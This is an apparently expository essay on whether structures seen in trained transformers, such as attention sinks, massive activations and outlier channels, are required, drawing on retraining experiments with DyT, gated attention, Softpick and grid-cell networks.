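The learning rate is the most obvious possible cause. Qiu and colleagues tried DyT at rates of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, and only the lowest converged. An even lower rate might have worked better, and Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 in their experiment. The low rate may also have raised the loss by itself. When Sun and colleagues cut their baseline's rate to a quarter, its loss rose by 0.16 with normalization still in place. Training the 2-billion-parameter baseline at 0.0005 would show how much of the 0.252 difference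 comes from the lower rate and how much from DyT.

However, a low learning rate doesn't guarantee equal performance. Abouzeid also used a learning rate of 0.0003 with AdamW and found that DyT raised the loss by 0.32. Those models had trained on only about 1 billion tokens, so DyT might have caught up with more training. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the loss curves for DyT and RMSNorm stayed close together throughout training, which suggests that a slow start isn't the whole explanation.

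The starting value of α may also matter. Zhu and colleagues found that it made little difference in most networks but noticeably affected language models, where wider models needed smaller values. With 2,048 channels, the best values were 1.0 in the attention blocks and 0.5 elsewhere, and with 4,096 channels they were 0.8 and 0.2. Abouzeid's models had 2,048 channels and started at 0.5 and 0.3. Qiu and colleagues describe a sweep over learning rates, but not over α. Zhu and colleagues also added a learned scaling factor after the token embeddings of their language models. Jiachen Zhu, the first author of the DyT paper, is also a co-author of Sun and colleagues' paper, so that group may have known how to make DyT work.

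Depth is a less likely explanation. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that DyT is fragile in deep networks because the hidden state can keep growing from block to block. Large inputs then fall on the flat parts of the tanh curve, where different values give almost the same output and gradients nearly vanish. But the model in which DyT succeeded was deeper (32 layers) than the one in which it failed (28 layers), and Zhu and colleagues' largest model had 80 layers.

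Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of rescaling, since a large value can no longer shrink the others. Adding gated attention let DyT train at the baseline's learning rate, although 0.002 worked best, and reduced the gap in loss to 0.084. Adding another gate after each DyT layer reduced the gap to 0.018. The gates helped in this setup, but the 7-billion-parameter model matched its baseline without them.

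The two studies differ in model size, learning rate, data and implementation, so neither isolates the reason for their disagreement. Swapping settings between them would be more informative than another independent comparison. One could train the 2-billion-parameter model with Zhu and colleagues' starting values and a wider range of learning rates, and the 7-billion-parameter model at the higher rate.

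The successful network is stronger evidence about what the task requires than the failed one. With a tolerance of about 0.02, which allows for rounding and for seed variation like that in Abouzeid's models, the 7-billion-parameter network is good evidence that next-token prediction doesn't require RMSNorm or activations in the thousands. The failure still matters to anyone who wants to use DyT, because it shows that the replacement may not work without careful tuning.

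### Giving both arms a fair chance

The ordinary recipe usually has an advantage, because researchers have spent years finding settings that suit it. If the changed recipe does worse with those same settings, the structure may look useful only because the changed recipe was poorly tuned. The opposite error occurs when someone tunes a new method carefully but not the baseline. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, for example, DyT's small advantage disappears if the baseline trains with a learning rate of 0.0006 instead of 0.0003, because the baseline's perplexity then falls to 10.0, the same as DyT's.

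Poor tuning of the changed recipe can hide a counterexample to the claim that the structure is required. Poor tuning of the baseline sets the standard too low, so a mediocre network without the structure may seem to be a counterexample when it isn't.

A reasonable rule is to give both arms the same tuning budget and to widen the range of settings until the best one no longer lies at the edge of the range. The budget should include settings that only one arm has. Zhu and colleagues compared starting values of α in training runs of 30 billion tokens, 15% of the length of their main runs.

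Differences in learning speed also make the structure harder to measure. He and colleagues argue that comparing outliers in architectures that converge at different speeds is unfair, because one network may be at an earlier stage of training. They therefore designed their block, which has no standard normalization layers, to learn as fast as the usual one. Its perplexity was 18.9 against the usual block's 19.1 at 100 million parameters, 16.2 for both at 320 million, and 13.9 for both at 1.2 billion. These results are further evidence that good performance doesn't require the usual normalization, although the block still normalizes queries and keys, and the training runs were short, at a few billion tokens.

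#### Matching parameters, tokens or time

A changed recipe may also add parameters. Qiu and colleagues kept the total constant by adjusting the width of the feed-forward blocks. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also changes the network in a second way. A control with the same number of extra parameters elsewhere, like the extra query heads in the experiments on gated attention, can show whether size alone explains an improvement.

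Models trained on the same number of tokens can take different amounts of computing time. Zhu and colleagues measured a 7-billion-parameter model on one processor and found that training steps took 8.2% less time with DyT than with RMSNorm. The DyT model could therefore process about 9% more tokens in the same time. By the conversion above, that would lower its loss by about 0.0075, closing most of the 0.01 gap. Computing time would matter to an engineer choosing between the two. It matters for a claim about what the task requires only if the claim includes a limit on training, because a network that reaches the same loss more slowly is still a counterexample.

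### When equality at one size fails at another

Many retraining experiments use small models, and a change that does no harm there can do harm in a larger one. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, give a clear example. Their attention function replaces softmax with

max(e^xᵢ − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^xⱼ − 1|

where x is the list of attention scores. If e^x is 3, 1 and 0.5 for three tokens, subtracting 1 gives 2, 0 and −0.5. The denominator is 2.5, so the weights are 0.8, 0 and 0. Softmax would have given 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. With Softpick, a token with a negative score gets no weight but still reduces the weight on the others, and a head can output nothing if all its scores are negative.

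Zuhri and colleagues trained one model per function at each of two sizes, using 52 billion tokens for the smaller size and 104 billion for the larger. ARC Easy consists of school science questions, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink ratio | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
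| ARC Easy | 60.4% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
| LAMBADA | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| WikiText perplexity | 23.85 | 24.32 | 15.10 | 17.87 |

The final training loss with Softpick was 0.004 higher at 340 million parameters, but 0.12 higher at 1.8 billion. If the rate from the 7-billion-parameter baseline applies here, closing the gap at 1.8 billion would take almost four times as many tokens. A researcher who tested only the smaller model could reasonably have concluded that the change was harmless.

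Zuhri and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that irrelevant tokens with negative scores accumulate in a long text and weaken the attention to relevant ones. If e^x is 5 for one token and 0.5 for ten others, the first gets a weight of 0.44, but with a hundred such tokens it gets 0.07. The other is that many heads stop contributing. After the first 10,000 training steps, 43% of heads in the larger model had an output close to zero for at least 95% of tokens, compared with 17% in the smaller one. By the end of training, these shares had fallen to 21% and 9%, so longer training might narrow the gap.

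Tuning is a third possible explanation, because the larger Softpick model used the same hyperparameters as its softmax counterpart. This could create a false effect of size. In DyT, for example, the best starting α gets smaller as the model gets wider, so a setting that works in a narrow model works less well in a wide one. The Softpick results therefore don't show that larger models need sinks, and the 15-billion-parameter models with gated attention are strong evidence that larger models don't need them.

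The effect of a change can also reverse more than once. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) compared DyT with LayerNorm in GPT-2-style models of five sizes, using three seeds per arm. The table gives the change in validation loss when DyT replaces LayerNorm, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Parameters | 1M tokens of data | 10M tokens | 118M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | −27.3% | +5.9% | +18.8% |
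| 124M | −9.6% | −12.3% | +12.8% |
| 354M | +4.3% | −24.1% | +13.4% |
| 1.3B | +2.1% | −1.8% | +10.4% |
| 3.78B | +1.7% | not run | +27.9% |

With 10 million tokens, DyT harms the smallest model, greatly helps the one with 354 million parameters and makes little difference at 1.3 billion. The results at any two of these sizes would not have predicted the result at the third. All the datasets are tiny for these models, with fewer than two distinct tokens per parameter, so the table provides little evidence about normal language-model training.

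The smallest experiment also shows why performance has to be measured on held-out data. With 1 million tokens, the 64-million-parameter LayerNorm model almost memorized its training text, reaching a training loss of 0.12 compared with 2.47 for DyT. But its validation loss was 9.38, compared with 6.82 for DyT. DyT therefore improved performance on held-out data, although comparing training losses would have made it look seriously harmful.

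Short runs can mislead in the same way as small models. Abouzeid also tested Derf, a relative of DyT with a steeper curve, and a modified Derf that keeps a running estimate of how large the activations are. With Muon as the optimizer, both trailed RMSNorm. After 100 steps, plain Derf trailed by 0.13 and the modified version by 0.43. After 1,000 steps, plain Derf trailed by 0.97 and the modified version by 0.15, so a 100-step pilot would have led to the wrong choice.

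### What average loss leaves out

Average loss gives each token equal weight, so it can hide the disappearance of a rare ability. Suppose an ability matters for one token in a thousand, and without the structure the network assigns the correct token a twentieth of its former probability. The loss on those tokens rises by 3, but the average rises by only 0.003, which would fall within a margin of 0.005. Researchers should therefore also test whatever they think the structure is for. Earlier examples include grammar in BERT, transfer to new image tasks, and performance on long texts, where models with and without gated attention differed most.

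For Softpick, the relevant test was finding a passkey hidden in a long text, since sharper attention might have made this easier. In the smaller models, accuracy at about 2,000 tokens was 91% with Softpick and 97% with softmax. The figures were 75% and 73% at about 3,100 tokens, and 66.5% and 70.5% at about 4,200. Softpick showed no clear benefit, and the six-point difference at about 2,000 tokens was not apparent from the training losses, which were nearly equal.

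The gap in performance between two networks can be much larger after quantization than before it. In He and colleagues' 125-million-parameter OPT models, the standard recipe had a perplexity of 16.00 and their best combination of block and optimizer had 14.71. Quantizing weights and activations to 8 bits raised these to 63.4 and 14.87. If the task includes running at 8 bits, only the standard network fails.

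Averages over benchmarks can also hide losses. When Qiu and colleagues added a learned scale before normalization in a 24-billion-parameter model, the average over 11 benchmarks rose by 0.3 points, but one mathematics score rose by 2.6 and one programming score fell by 2.0. These differences may be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone, so a one-point margin would be unrealistic for a single test of that size.

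Requiring equivalence on every ability also makes the overall comparison harder to pass. If two recipes are equal and each of ten independent tests has a 95% chance of showing it, all ten will pass only about 60% of the time. Researchers can limit this problem by choosing a few abilities in advance, based on what the structure supposedly does, and training enough networks to test those properly.

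## What a disappearance shows

If a retrained network lacks a structure S and still performs within the tolerance, S is not required in any class that contains that network, provided no network in the class has a much lower loss. The tolerance is measured from the best loss in the class, so a much better network could put the retrained one outside it.

The original network may have relied on S even if a retrained network does the task without it. LLaMA2-7B fell to chance accuracy when Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed four of its values, even though their GPT-2 with extra attention parameters never developed such values. The new network may also do by other means what the original did with S, so the disappearance doesn't show that S was an accident. And if the new network has a different architecture, the original architecture might still need S. In Ran-Milo's small task, a nearly perfect one-layer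 network with softmax attention provably needs a sink, but one with ReLU attention doesn't.

### By-product, workaround or training aid

A structure is a *by-product* if the training recipe produces it but the network doesn't benefit from it. The alignment of outliers with single channels is probably a by-product, because Elhage, Lasenby and Olah removed it with random rotations, added nothing to replace it, and saw essentially the same loss.

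A structure is a *workaround* if it does a useful job that the network could do another way. Attention sinks under ordinary softmax are an example. They let the network silence a head, but a gate can do that without a sink.

A *training aid* helps the optimizer reach good weights, but the finished network may no longer need it. The class-selective units that ResNet-50 develops early in training seem to be an example.

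Some properties of a structure can be useful while others are by-products. In a massive activation, the choice of channel might be a by-product even if the length of the token's vector is useful.

S could disappear without a change in performance in all three cases. Researchers can use a *substitution test* to tell a by-product from a workaround. They guess what job S does, then suppress S in two retrained networks, only one of which has another way to do that job. If S is a workaround for that job, only the network without the substitute should perform worse.

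### One large channel as a volume control

Qiu and colleagues' study of outlier channels is the most extensive test of this kind. They propose that these channels perform *outlier-driven rescaling*, in which a large value makes normalization shrink all the other values.

RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, so the length of a hidden state normally doesn't affect what a block computes. An outlier lets the length of the block's input vary. Suppose a hidden state has 101 channels, of which 100 hold the value 1 and one, the outlier, holds x. RMSNorm divides each value by √(100 + x²), multiplies it by √101, and then multiplies it by the channel's learned scale, here 0.004 for the outlier and 1 for the others.

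| x | Each ordinary channel after RMSNorm | Outlier before its learned scale | Outlier after its learned scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 9.5 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.04 |

Raising x from 10 to 100 makes everything else the next block receives seven times smaller. The small learned scale also matters, because without it the output would have the same length for every x and would consist mostly of the outlier.

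Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. If the outlier accounts for a fraction r of the vector's length, and its learned scale is at most ε times the largest scale, then the root-mean-square size of the output is at most the largest scale times √(1 − r² + ε²r²). When x = 100, r is 0.995 and the upper bound is about 0.10, as in the table.

If outliers work this way, their learned scales should be very small. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters, the learned scale for the outlier channel, 304, fell as low as 0.004, while most other scales stayed close to 1. Attention sinks similarly have small value vectors, which limit their contribution. But a network might also learn a small scale to filter out a useless large value, so the scales alone don't show that the outlier has a function.

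### Suppression with and without a substitute

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and suppressed the outliers in several ways. The simplest, clipping, caps every value in the hidden state at a threshold. *PreAffine* multiplies each channel by a learned number before normalization, so a modest value in the hidden state can become large inside the normalization. *GatedNorm* multiplies each normalized channel by a gate between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the normalized hidden state.

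| Attention | Change | Largest activation | Loss | Difference from same attention, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 6,000 | 1.964 | |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 100 | Training diverged | | |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 10 | Training diverged | | |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 | |
| Gated | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |
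| Gated | Clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |
| Gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | −0.003 |
| Gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | −0.006 |

Clipping at 100 makes training diverge in a model without gated attention, while PreAffine and GatedNorm reduce the outliers and slightly improve the loss in models that have it. This difference in attention exaggerates the contrast between the methods. Among the models with gated attention, the differences in loss range only from +0.003 to −0.006. Qiu and colleagues report one loss per recipe, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.003 to 0.008 in Abouzeid's 1-billion-parameter models, so these differences could all be due to chance.

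The divergence is much stronger evidence. Clipping at 10 made training diverge with ordinary attention but worsened the result by only 0.003 with gated attention. The cap was the same in both models, so it ruined training only when the heads had no gate, as one would expect if they were using large values to suppress their own output.

Still, this doesn't show that ordinary attention requires large activations. Qiu and colleagues trained all the clipped models at a learning rate of 0.0043, and a lower rate might have prevented the divergence. Liang and colleagues' penalized GPT-2 models kept their activations below 20 without gates and reached a better perplexity than their baselines. Clipping normally blocks the gradient of any value it cuts off, whereas a penalty keeps pushing that value down.

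A change to the feed-forward blocks gave a similar pattern. These blocks usually contain the swish function, which has no upper limit. Replacing it with a sigmoid, which never exceeds 1, lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. With gated attention, the same replacement lowered the loss by 0.002. The gate therefore seems to prevent the increase in loss, but that conclusion depends on a difference of 0.013 calculated from four single runs. If the loss varied across seeds as much as it did in Abouzeid's models, the standard error of that difference would be between 0.006 and 0.016.

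#### A substitute that does more than the original

GatedNorm can do more than an outlier because it adjusts each channel separately, while an outlier shrinks all the other channels by the same factor. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate with a single value per token, which is much closer to what an outlier does. This gate reduced the outliers about as much as the full version, but the model's performance was close to the baseline's.

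This result is better evidence for the rescaling hypothesis than the lower loss with GatedNorm. It suggests that a gate can do what the outlier did without hurting performance, and that the extra improvement comes from finer control than the outlier provided. GatedNorm's better scores therefore don't show that outliers had been hurting the network's performance. In the 24-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, and more than a third of the gain came from a single mathematics test.

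A useful control would be a GatedNorm whose gates can't fall below 0.5, like the limited gate in the gated-attention experiments. If outliers returned, that would mean they had disappeared because the gate could turn channels down, not because of the extra parameters or multiplication.

### Structures that move

With PreAffine, the large value mostly moves from the hidden state into the normalization. In one channel, the learned multiplier before normalization reached 7.19, while the learned scale after normalization was only 0.06. A value of 100 in that channel would become 719 inside the normalization, shrink the other channels, and then be scaled down to almost nothing. A researcher who measured only the hidden state would miss this.

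The outliers in the PreAffine model surged during the first tenth of training and then faded. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the network relied on large activations until the learned numbers had grown enough to replace them. The GatedNorm model had no early surge. Quantizing weights and activations to 4 bits also hurt the PreAffine model most, lowering its average benchmark score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.5 for gated attention alone and 1.2 for GatedNorm.

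#### The learned sinks in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models do something similar for attention. Each head has a learned number b that enters the denominator of softmax, so the weight on token i is

e^xᵢ / (e^b + Σⱼ e^xⱼ)

where x is the list of scores. Suppose ten tokens all score 0 and b is 4.5. The denominator is then about 100, each token gets 1% of the weight, and the head's output is a tenth of what it would be under ordinary softmax. This has the same effect as a sink that takes 90% of the weight.

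Qiu and colleagues found that, by the usual measures, the real tokens in gpt-oss no longer show attention sinks or massive activations. The heads can still reduce their output through b, however. The result therefore shows that no real token has to act as a sink, but not whether a network could work without any equivalent.

The outlier channels remained. This makes sense if they serve RMSNorm, because b acts only inside softmax. Qiu and colleagues' own retraining also fits this explanation. A model with *linear attention*, which doesn't normalize attention weights with softmax, had no massive activations but kept its outlier channels. Its largest activation was 510, and adding GatedNorm lowered this to 110.

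### A job that ends with training

Massive activations may also help during training by weakening the gradient that an attention sink concentrates on one token. Chen and colleagues call a token a *gradient sink* if the gradient at its normalized attention input is several times the average for other early tokens. In their 300-million-parameter model, the first token's gradient was about 40 times that average in the median layer.

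The modification, V-scale, multiplies each value vector v by |v|² / (|v|² + C), where C is a learned number for each head. Sink tokens have small value vectors, so their factor is close to zero. If |v|² is a ninth of C, the factor is 0.1, and a tenth of the gradient perpendicular to v passes back. V-scale reduced the median ratio to 5.6, and the massive activations also shrank.

No gradients flow through a network once training is over. If massive activations only weaken gradients, they serve no purpose in the finished network. Zeroing them could still ruin its performance, because its other weights have adapted to them.

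The version that changes only the gradients has the same forward pass as an ordinary transformer, so the trained network belongs to the original class. If it also matched the baseline's loss, that would show that an ordinary transformer can do the task with much smaller activations. But Chen and colleagues' main performance comparison uses the full V-scale, which also shrinks the value vectors in the forward pass. At 1 billion parameters, the V-scale model scored 51.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 51.6% for the baseline. On a test of finding one of several facts in a 2,048-token text, it scored 71.6%, compared with 65.0% for the baseline.

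#### What sets the size

To find which property of the token weakens the gradient, McClendon and colleagues deleted the large channels one at a time. They found that the gradient depended on the overall size of the token's hidden state. Deleting the largest channel changed that size by only about 5%, and its effect on the gradient was in line with that of the other large channels. So if massive activations serve to weaken the gradient, they do it through the overall size of the hidden state rather than through a single huge value.

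They also enlarged either the largest channel alone or the top 16 together, increasing the token's overall size by the same amount each time. Further training removed 73% of the excess in one case and 71% in the other. The model had 51 million parameters and its largest channel wasn't much larger than the rest, so a large model might behave differently.

The height of the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so four times as much decay would halve the height. A massive activation's exact size may therefore be a by-product of the training settings, even if a long vector is useful. McClendon and colleagues similarly call a functional role and these training dynamics "compatible descriptions at different levels".

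#### A rival explanation

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues that massive activations serve a function in the forward pass. Attention blends information from different tokens, and too much blending makes the tokens hard to tell apart. On this account, attention sinks limit blending among ordinary tokens, and massive activations limit blending between those tokens and the sink. Removing the sink token's value vector restored the sinks even with massive activations fully suppressed. This fits the explanation, because a token without a value vector can't pass information to other tokens.

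Chen and colleagues' gradient-only version is evidence that massive activations don't form mainly to limit blending. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, so any need to limit blending should remain, yet the massive activations shrank. They did not disappear entirely, so both explanations could still be partly right.

### How outliers can be both "essential" and removable

Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling "essential" in their title, yet they greatly reduce the outliers without harming performance. These claims are compatible because rescaling can be essential even if the large values that usually produce it are not. PreAffine would refute the claim that the hidden state must contain values in the thousands, but not the claim that a network must be able to rescale its inputs, because a PreAffine network still does so.

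The claim about rescaling is stronger than the evidence for it. The linear-attention model reached a loss of 1.933 (1.964 − 0.031), although Qiu and colleagues list its attention as having no rescaling. The design they cite, Gated DeltaNet, has learned gates, so it may rescale in another way. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model with Dynamic Tanh also matched its baseline without RMSNorm, although it kept softmax and had strong sinks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why rescaling would be necessary.

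The claim would also be impossible to refute if every good network without outliers counted as rescaling in some other way. One remedy is to define rescaling by a measurement, such as how much the length of a block's input varies between tokens. A good network in which that length hardly varied would then be a counterexample.

Vemula describes the wider debate as one between a "removable artifact" and a "functional necessity". A workaround is neither, because it has a function but the network can do without it. In Vemula's 290-million-parameter model, normalizing the queries and keys reduced the largest channel from 28.3 times the median to 6.8 times, with similar perplexity. So a channel that dominant is not necessary at this size, but it might still have been useful in the ordinary model.

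### When "removable" is taken to mean "useless"

Chavan and colleagues conclude that outliers are "optimization artifacts rather than functionally meaningful features". Their method, S2D, fine-tunes a trained model while shrinking the directions that its weight matrices amplify most. In the image-and-text model SigLIP2, S2D lowered the largest activation from 1,166 to 615 in one layer and from 176 to 60 in another. Accuracy on ImageNet was 85.0% with or without S2D. After 4-bit quantization with one standard method, accuracy was 73.0% with S2D and 65.6% without it.

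These results support using S2D, but not the conclusion about function. An activation of 615 is still very large, so the structure has shrunk but not disappeared. Fine-tuning also changes the other weights, which could then take over whatever the outliers did. Earlier in the paper, Chavan and colleagues make the weaker claim that outliers are not "functionally necessary", which is closer to what their evidence supports.

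A structure can disappear without hurting performance and still have had a function in the original network. Networks with gated attention, for example, perform at least as well as ordinary ones and have almost no attention sinks. But the sinks disappeared only when the gate could close, which suggests that ordinary networks use them as a workaround for lacking such a gate.

Chavan and colleagues also point out that outliers are larger in SigLIP than in the older CLIP, and larger still in SigLIP2, which had the most training. The three models share an architecture but differ in their data and training objectives as well as in the amount of training. Even if longer training makes the outliers larger, they may still have a function, because useful structures can also grow during training. Chavan and colleagues suggest applying S2D during pre-training in future work, which would be a better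 test of whether the outliers have a function.

Sun and colleagues conclude, more carefully, that the overlap between massive activations and attention sinks reflects incidental interactions "rather than a functional necessity", because they could suppress each separately with little increase in perplexity. The overlap could still be useful in the standard design, where, according to Sun and colleagues, massive activations help create the sinks.

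### Reading the two results together

Worse performance after suppressing a structure is ambiguous too, because the change may have damaged something else. Sun and colleagues replaced 32 attention heads of 128 channels each with 512 heads of 8 channels. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 11.0%, and perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.7. Such narrow heads may also be worse at matching queries to keys, so the rise in perplexity doesn't show that the sinks were helping. Adding a substitute for the structure's function helps separate these explanations, because it should repair only the harm caused by losing that function.

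The table assumes that both networks actually lack S and that there were enough runs to distinguish harm from chance.

| Suppression without a substitute | Suppression with a substitute | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | No harm | The original class does not require S. S was a by-product, or the network found its own replacement. |
| Harm | No harm | S probably did the job that the substitute does. The class that includes the substitute does not require S, but the original class still might. |
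| Harm | Less harm | The substitute does part of the job, or repairs part of some other damage. |
| Harm | Equal harm | S did a different job, the substitute doesn't work, or the method of suppression causes the harm. |
| No harm | Harm | The original class does not require S, and the substitute is harmful or badly tuned. |

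## What persistence shows

A structure that returns in every retrained network may still not be required, because the networks can all share the part of the training recipe that produces it. For example, Sun and colleagues trained fifteen 7-billion-parameter models, each with one change to the original recipe's learning rate, weight decay, Adam averaging, training length, normalization or feed-forward blocks. All fifteen had attention sinks, with sink ratios from 18.6% to 73.9%. The feed-forward blocks produce most of the massive activations, but changing those blocks made sinks more common.

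| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, the Llama design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU, an older design | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| A single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| None, with extra attention layers instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

All fifteen recipes used softmax attention with 128-channel heads and no gate, so they were not a random sample of all possible recipes. If they had been, the formula for repeated seeds would put the share without sinks at no more than 18%. In the same setup, adding gates nearly eliminated the sinks, and shrinking the heads to 8 channels cut the sink ratio to 4.1%, although perplexity rose to 11.3. Anyone who had stopped after the first fifteen recipes would have had fifteen results that agreed on a false claim. Overdetermination can also produce false agreement if no arm removes two causes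 at once.

Training may also never reach the networks that lack the structure, just as nothing steers ordinary training with Adam toward a rotated Llama without outlier channels. More runs of the same kind wouldn't reveal such a network, and only a proof that the structure is necessary could rule one out.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Population biologists faced this problem with mathematical models. Every model of an ecosystem simplifies something, so any result might come from the simplification. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), Richard Levins proposed studying the same question with several models that simplify in different ways but share a central biological assumption. If the models all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

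In a 1993 critique of Levins's paper, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued that if we know at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply is also true. But if every model is false, their agreement guarantees nothing and may only reflect something the models share that isn't found in nature. Orzack and Sober also doubted that models sharing a central assumption are independent in any useful sense.

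Retraining avoids part of this objection because a trained network is a real member of the class under study, whereas an ecological model is a simplified description of something else. Each run therefore establishes a fact about one network in the class. The problem of coverage remains, since the arms never include every good network.

Michael Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that agreement supports a conditional claim. Researchers look for what the agreeing models share and conclude that the result will follow wherever this common core is present and nothing interferes. His main example is the Volterra principle, according to which a poison that harms both predators and prey increases the number of prey relative to predators. Many models that differ in other respects imply this, because in all of them predators grow in number by eating prey and prey die by being eaten. Biologists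 have to study a particular lake to find out whether its fish interact in this way, and so whether the principle applies there.

On this view, the fifteen recipes support the claim that transformers with large, ungated softmax heads develop sinks when trained on ordinary text. The gated models don't contradict that claim. Researchers can also use Weisberg's approach to choose the next experiment, by listing everything the agreeing arms share and then changing whatever most plausibly produces the structure. Here, adding a gate changed the result, while testing a sixteenth learning rate would have added little evidence.

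### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2021), in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that two systems that perform the same task are more likely to be alike if the task is hard, because a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one. They call this the *contravariance principle*, and it gives a reason to expect agreement even between systems as different as brains and artificial networks. If it is right, persistence is better evidence when the task is hard.

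The principle certainly holds when one task contains another. If task B includes everything in task A and something more, every network that does B also does A, so B can't have more solutions than A in the same class at the same tolerance. The hundred fine-tuned BERTs fit this pattern, because adding to their task the sentences designed to catch a shortcut would rule out at least the models that did worst on those sentences.

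The argument is weaker when the harder task doesn't contain the easier one. Translating a novel may be harder than adding two numbers, but that doesn't tell us which has more solutions. Researchers also tend to use larger networks for harder tasks, and a larger network can have many more ways of doing the same thing. Even when the set of solutions does shrink, the solutions that drop out may be the ones with the structure. If 60 of 100 solutions have it and a stricter task leaves ten, any number of those ten might have it.

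Symmetries are a more basic limit. If rotating the hidden states removes a structure, making the task harder can't make that structure necessary. The contravariance principle should therefore work better for broad descriptions of what a network represents than for the behaviour of single units, which was the subject of a long dispute in neuroscience.

### Grid cells

In 2005, neuroscientists reported that certain cells in a rodent's entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, fire when the animal is at any of several evenly spaced places. These places form a triangular lattice across the floor, with each place surrounded by six others in a hexagon. These *grid cells* come in groups called *modules*. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, which fire when the animal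 is at one or a few places.

Grid cells seem to help with *path integration*, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. An animal that walks three metres east and four metres north can work out, without landmarks, that it is five metres from where it started. Several groups therefore trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to perform path integration and looked for grid cells inside them.

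Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei (2018) trained networks to output coordinates and found lattices resembling those of grid cells, though often square. In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported hexagonal patterns in a network trained with heavy dropout. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) then offered an explanation of why trained networks develop the lattices. Levins's argument applies here to a brain and a computer program. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, found Banino's result striking because the model came "from a totally different perspective", as quoted in The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

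#### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by retraining on a much larger scale. Their networks received a starting point and a series of velocities in a simulated square room, 2.2 metres on each side, and had to output the current position. The researchers trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the recurrent architecture, the activation function, the optimizer, the seed and how the output encoded position. A network passed if its average error was below 10 centimetres.

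The study looked for grid cells using the *grid score*, which compares a unit's activity map with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal lattice matches itself when rotated by 60° but not by 30°. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above 0.8.

Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, and only about 10% of those had a grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). Roughly 8,900 networks therefore tracked position without grid-like units, and each is a counterexample to the claim that path integration requires grid cells.

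The 10% figure is harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on recipes close to those that had already produced grids and set a lenient criterion, both of which raise the rate. There is also no natural way to sample recipes at random, so anyone could raise or lower the rate by running more networks of one kind. It is more informative that the networks with grids differed from the rest in their *target encoding*, the form in which a network has to report its position.

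| Target encoding | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical coordinates | No |
| Distance and angle | No |
| Gaussian: each output unit is most active at one place and fades with distance | No more than in filtered noise |
| Difference of Gaussians: the same, minus a broader bump | Rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes: a version in which the two bumps have equal totals | Often, at well-chosen widths |
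| Difference of softmaxes, with varied widths and several places per unit | No |

Networks learned to track position with all of these encodings. The last encoding is the closest to real place cells, which differ in width and often fire at several places. Networks trained with it had errors as low as those trained with the encoding that produced grids.

#### How the target produces the lattice

The theory that Sorscher and colleagues proposed in 2019 explains much of this table. Any pattern over the floor is a sum of waves, and a network with limited capacity does best to represent the strongest waves in its target. If the target subtracts a bump of width σ₂ from a narrower one of width σ₁, and the two have equal totals, the strength of a wave with frequency k is proportional to

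exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

For widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, this is zero at k = 0 and largest at a wavelength of about 78 centimetres. The hidden units therefore favour waves of that length. The theory predicts that, when activity can't be negative, they will combine three such waves, at 60° to each other, into a hexagonal lattice. A plain Gaussian has only the first term, which is largest at k = 0, so its strongest component is constant across the room.

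The formula also implies that doubling both widths doubles the wavelength. Schaeffer and colleagues found that grid spacing did increase with the target's width. Because researchers set the spacing through the target, it can't serve as a prediction about the brain. Almost every network also had only one spacing, whereas an animal has several modules with different spacings.

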